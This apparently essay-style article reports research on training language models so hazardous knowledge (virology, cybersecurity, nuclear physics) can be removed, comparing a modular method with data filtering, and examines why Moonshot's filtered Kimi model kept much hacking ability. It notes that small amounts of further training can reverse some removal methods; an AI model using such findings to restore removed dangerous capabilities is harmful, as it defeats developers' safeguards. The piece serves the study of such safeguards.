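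The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM did about as well as filtering at keeping or removing knowledge of each subject, and used a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate filtered models. MaxEnt looked effective at first, but a small amount of further training reversed most of its effect.

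When half the training data had no labels, GRAM still lowered the compute ratio on removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering lowered it only to 0.85. With complete labels, a simpler method performed about as well as GRAM. It trains a base model without the hazardous text, then a small add-on for each subject. But the add-ons interfered with one another when several were on, and the method did no better than filtering when labels were missing.

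Across seven model sizes up to 5 billion weights, performance on removed subjects fell further behind as models grew, and relearning recovered less. The weaker recovery is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the relearning text stayed at about half a million tokens while the training data grew. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

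The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks, and don't know how later training to follow instructions would affect the separation. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied GRAM to any production model and may never do so. According to both accounts, some hazardous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

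### Hacking ability without hacking lessons

Entanglement of this kind may explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept much of its hacking ability after its developer filtered the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced the model, which is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, in October 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, after which it could no longer monitor how people used them. It therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training data but kept general coding, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures.

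The Indian Express reports that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so filtering undid only part of the progress between the two generations. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, although the 9.5-point drop is small relative to the unfiltered model's score of 90.5.

The most interesting explanation is that the model rebuilt much of the ability from general skill. To find a vulnerability, a programmer has to understand what a program does, notice an input that its author did not expect, and write code to check the idea. Ordinary debugging requires the same skills. Biology questions often depend on facts that somebody had to observe, such as which mutations appeared in a laboratory experiment, and a model can't work these out from general principles. If so, filtering would be much better at keeping out facts than skills. This would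 also match the results of deleting memorised text from OLMo-2, which lost many facts but hardly any ability in logic.

The filter may also have left a lot of relevant material in place. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found and removed such material from the text for a middle stage of training and from the tasks for reinforcement learning. If the web text from the first stage of training still included articles about security, the model could have learned a good deal from them. Moonshot also aimed only to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which doesn't require removing the model's ability to hack.

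I think general skill explains a large part of the result, because hacking and debugging overlap so much, but comparing two scores can't show how large. A better test would be to remove the material from every stage of training, then measure factual questions about cyberattacks separately from practical tasks. If the filtered model failed the questions but still found the vulnerabilities, documents missed by the filter would be an unlikely explanation for its remaining skill. In that case, a developer who wanted a much lower hacking score would probably have to accept a model that is worse at ordinary programming.
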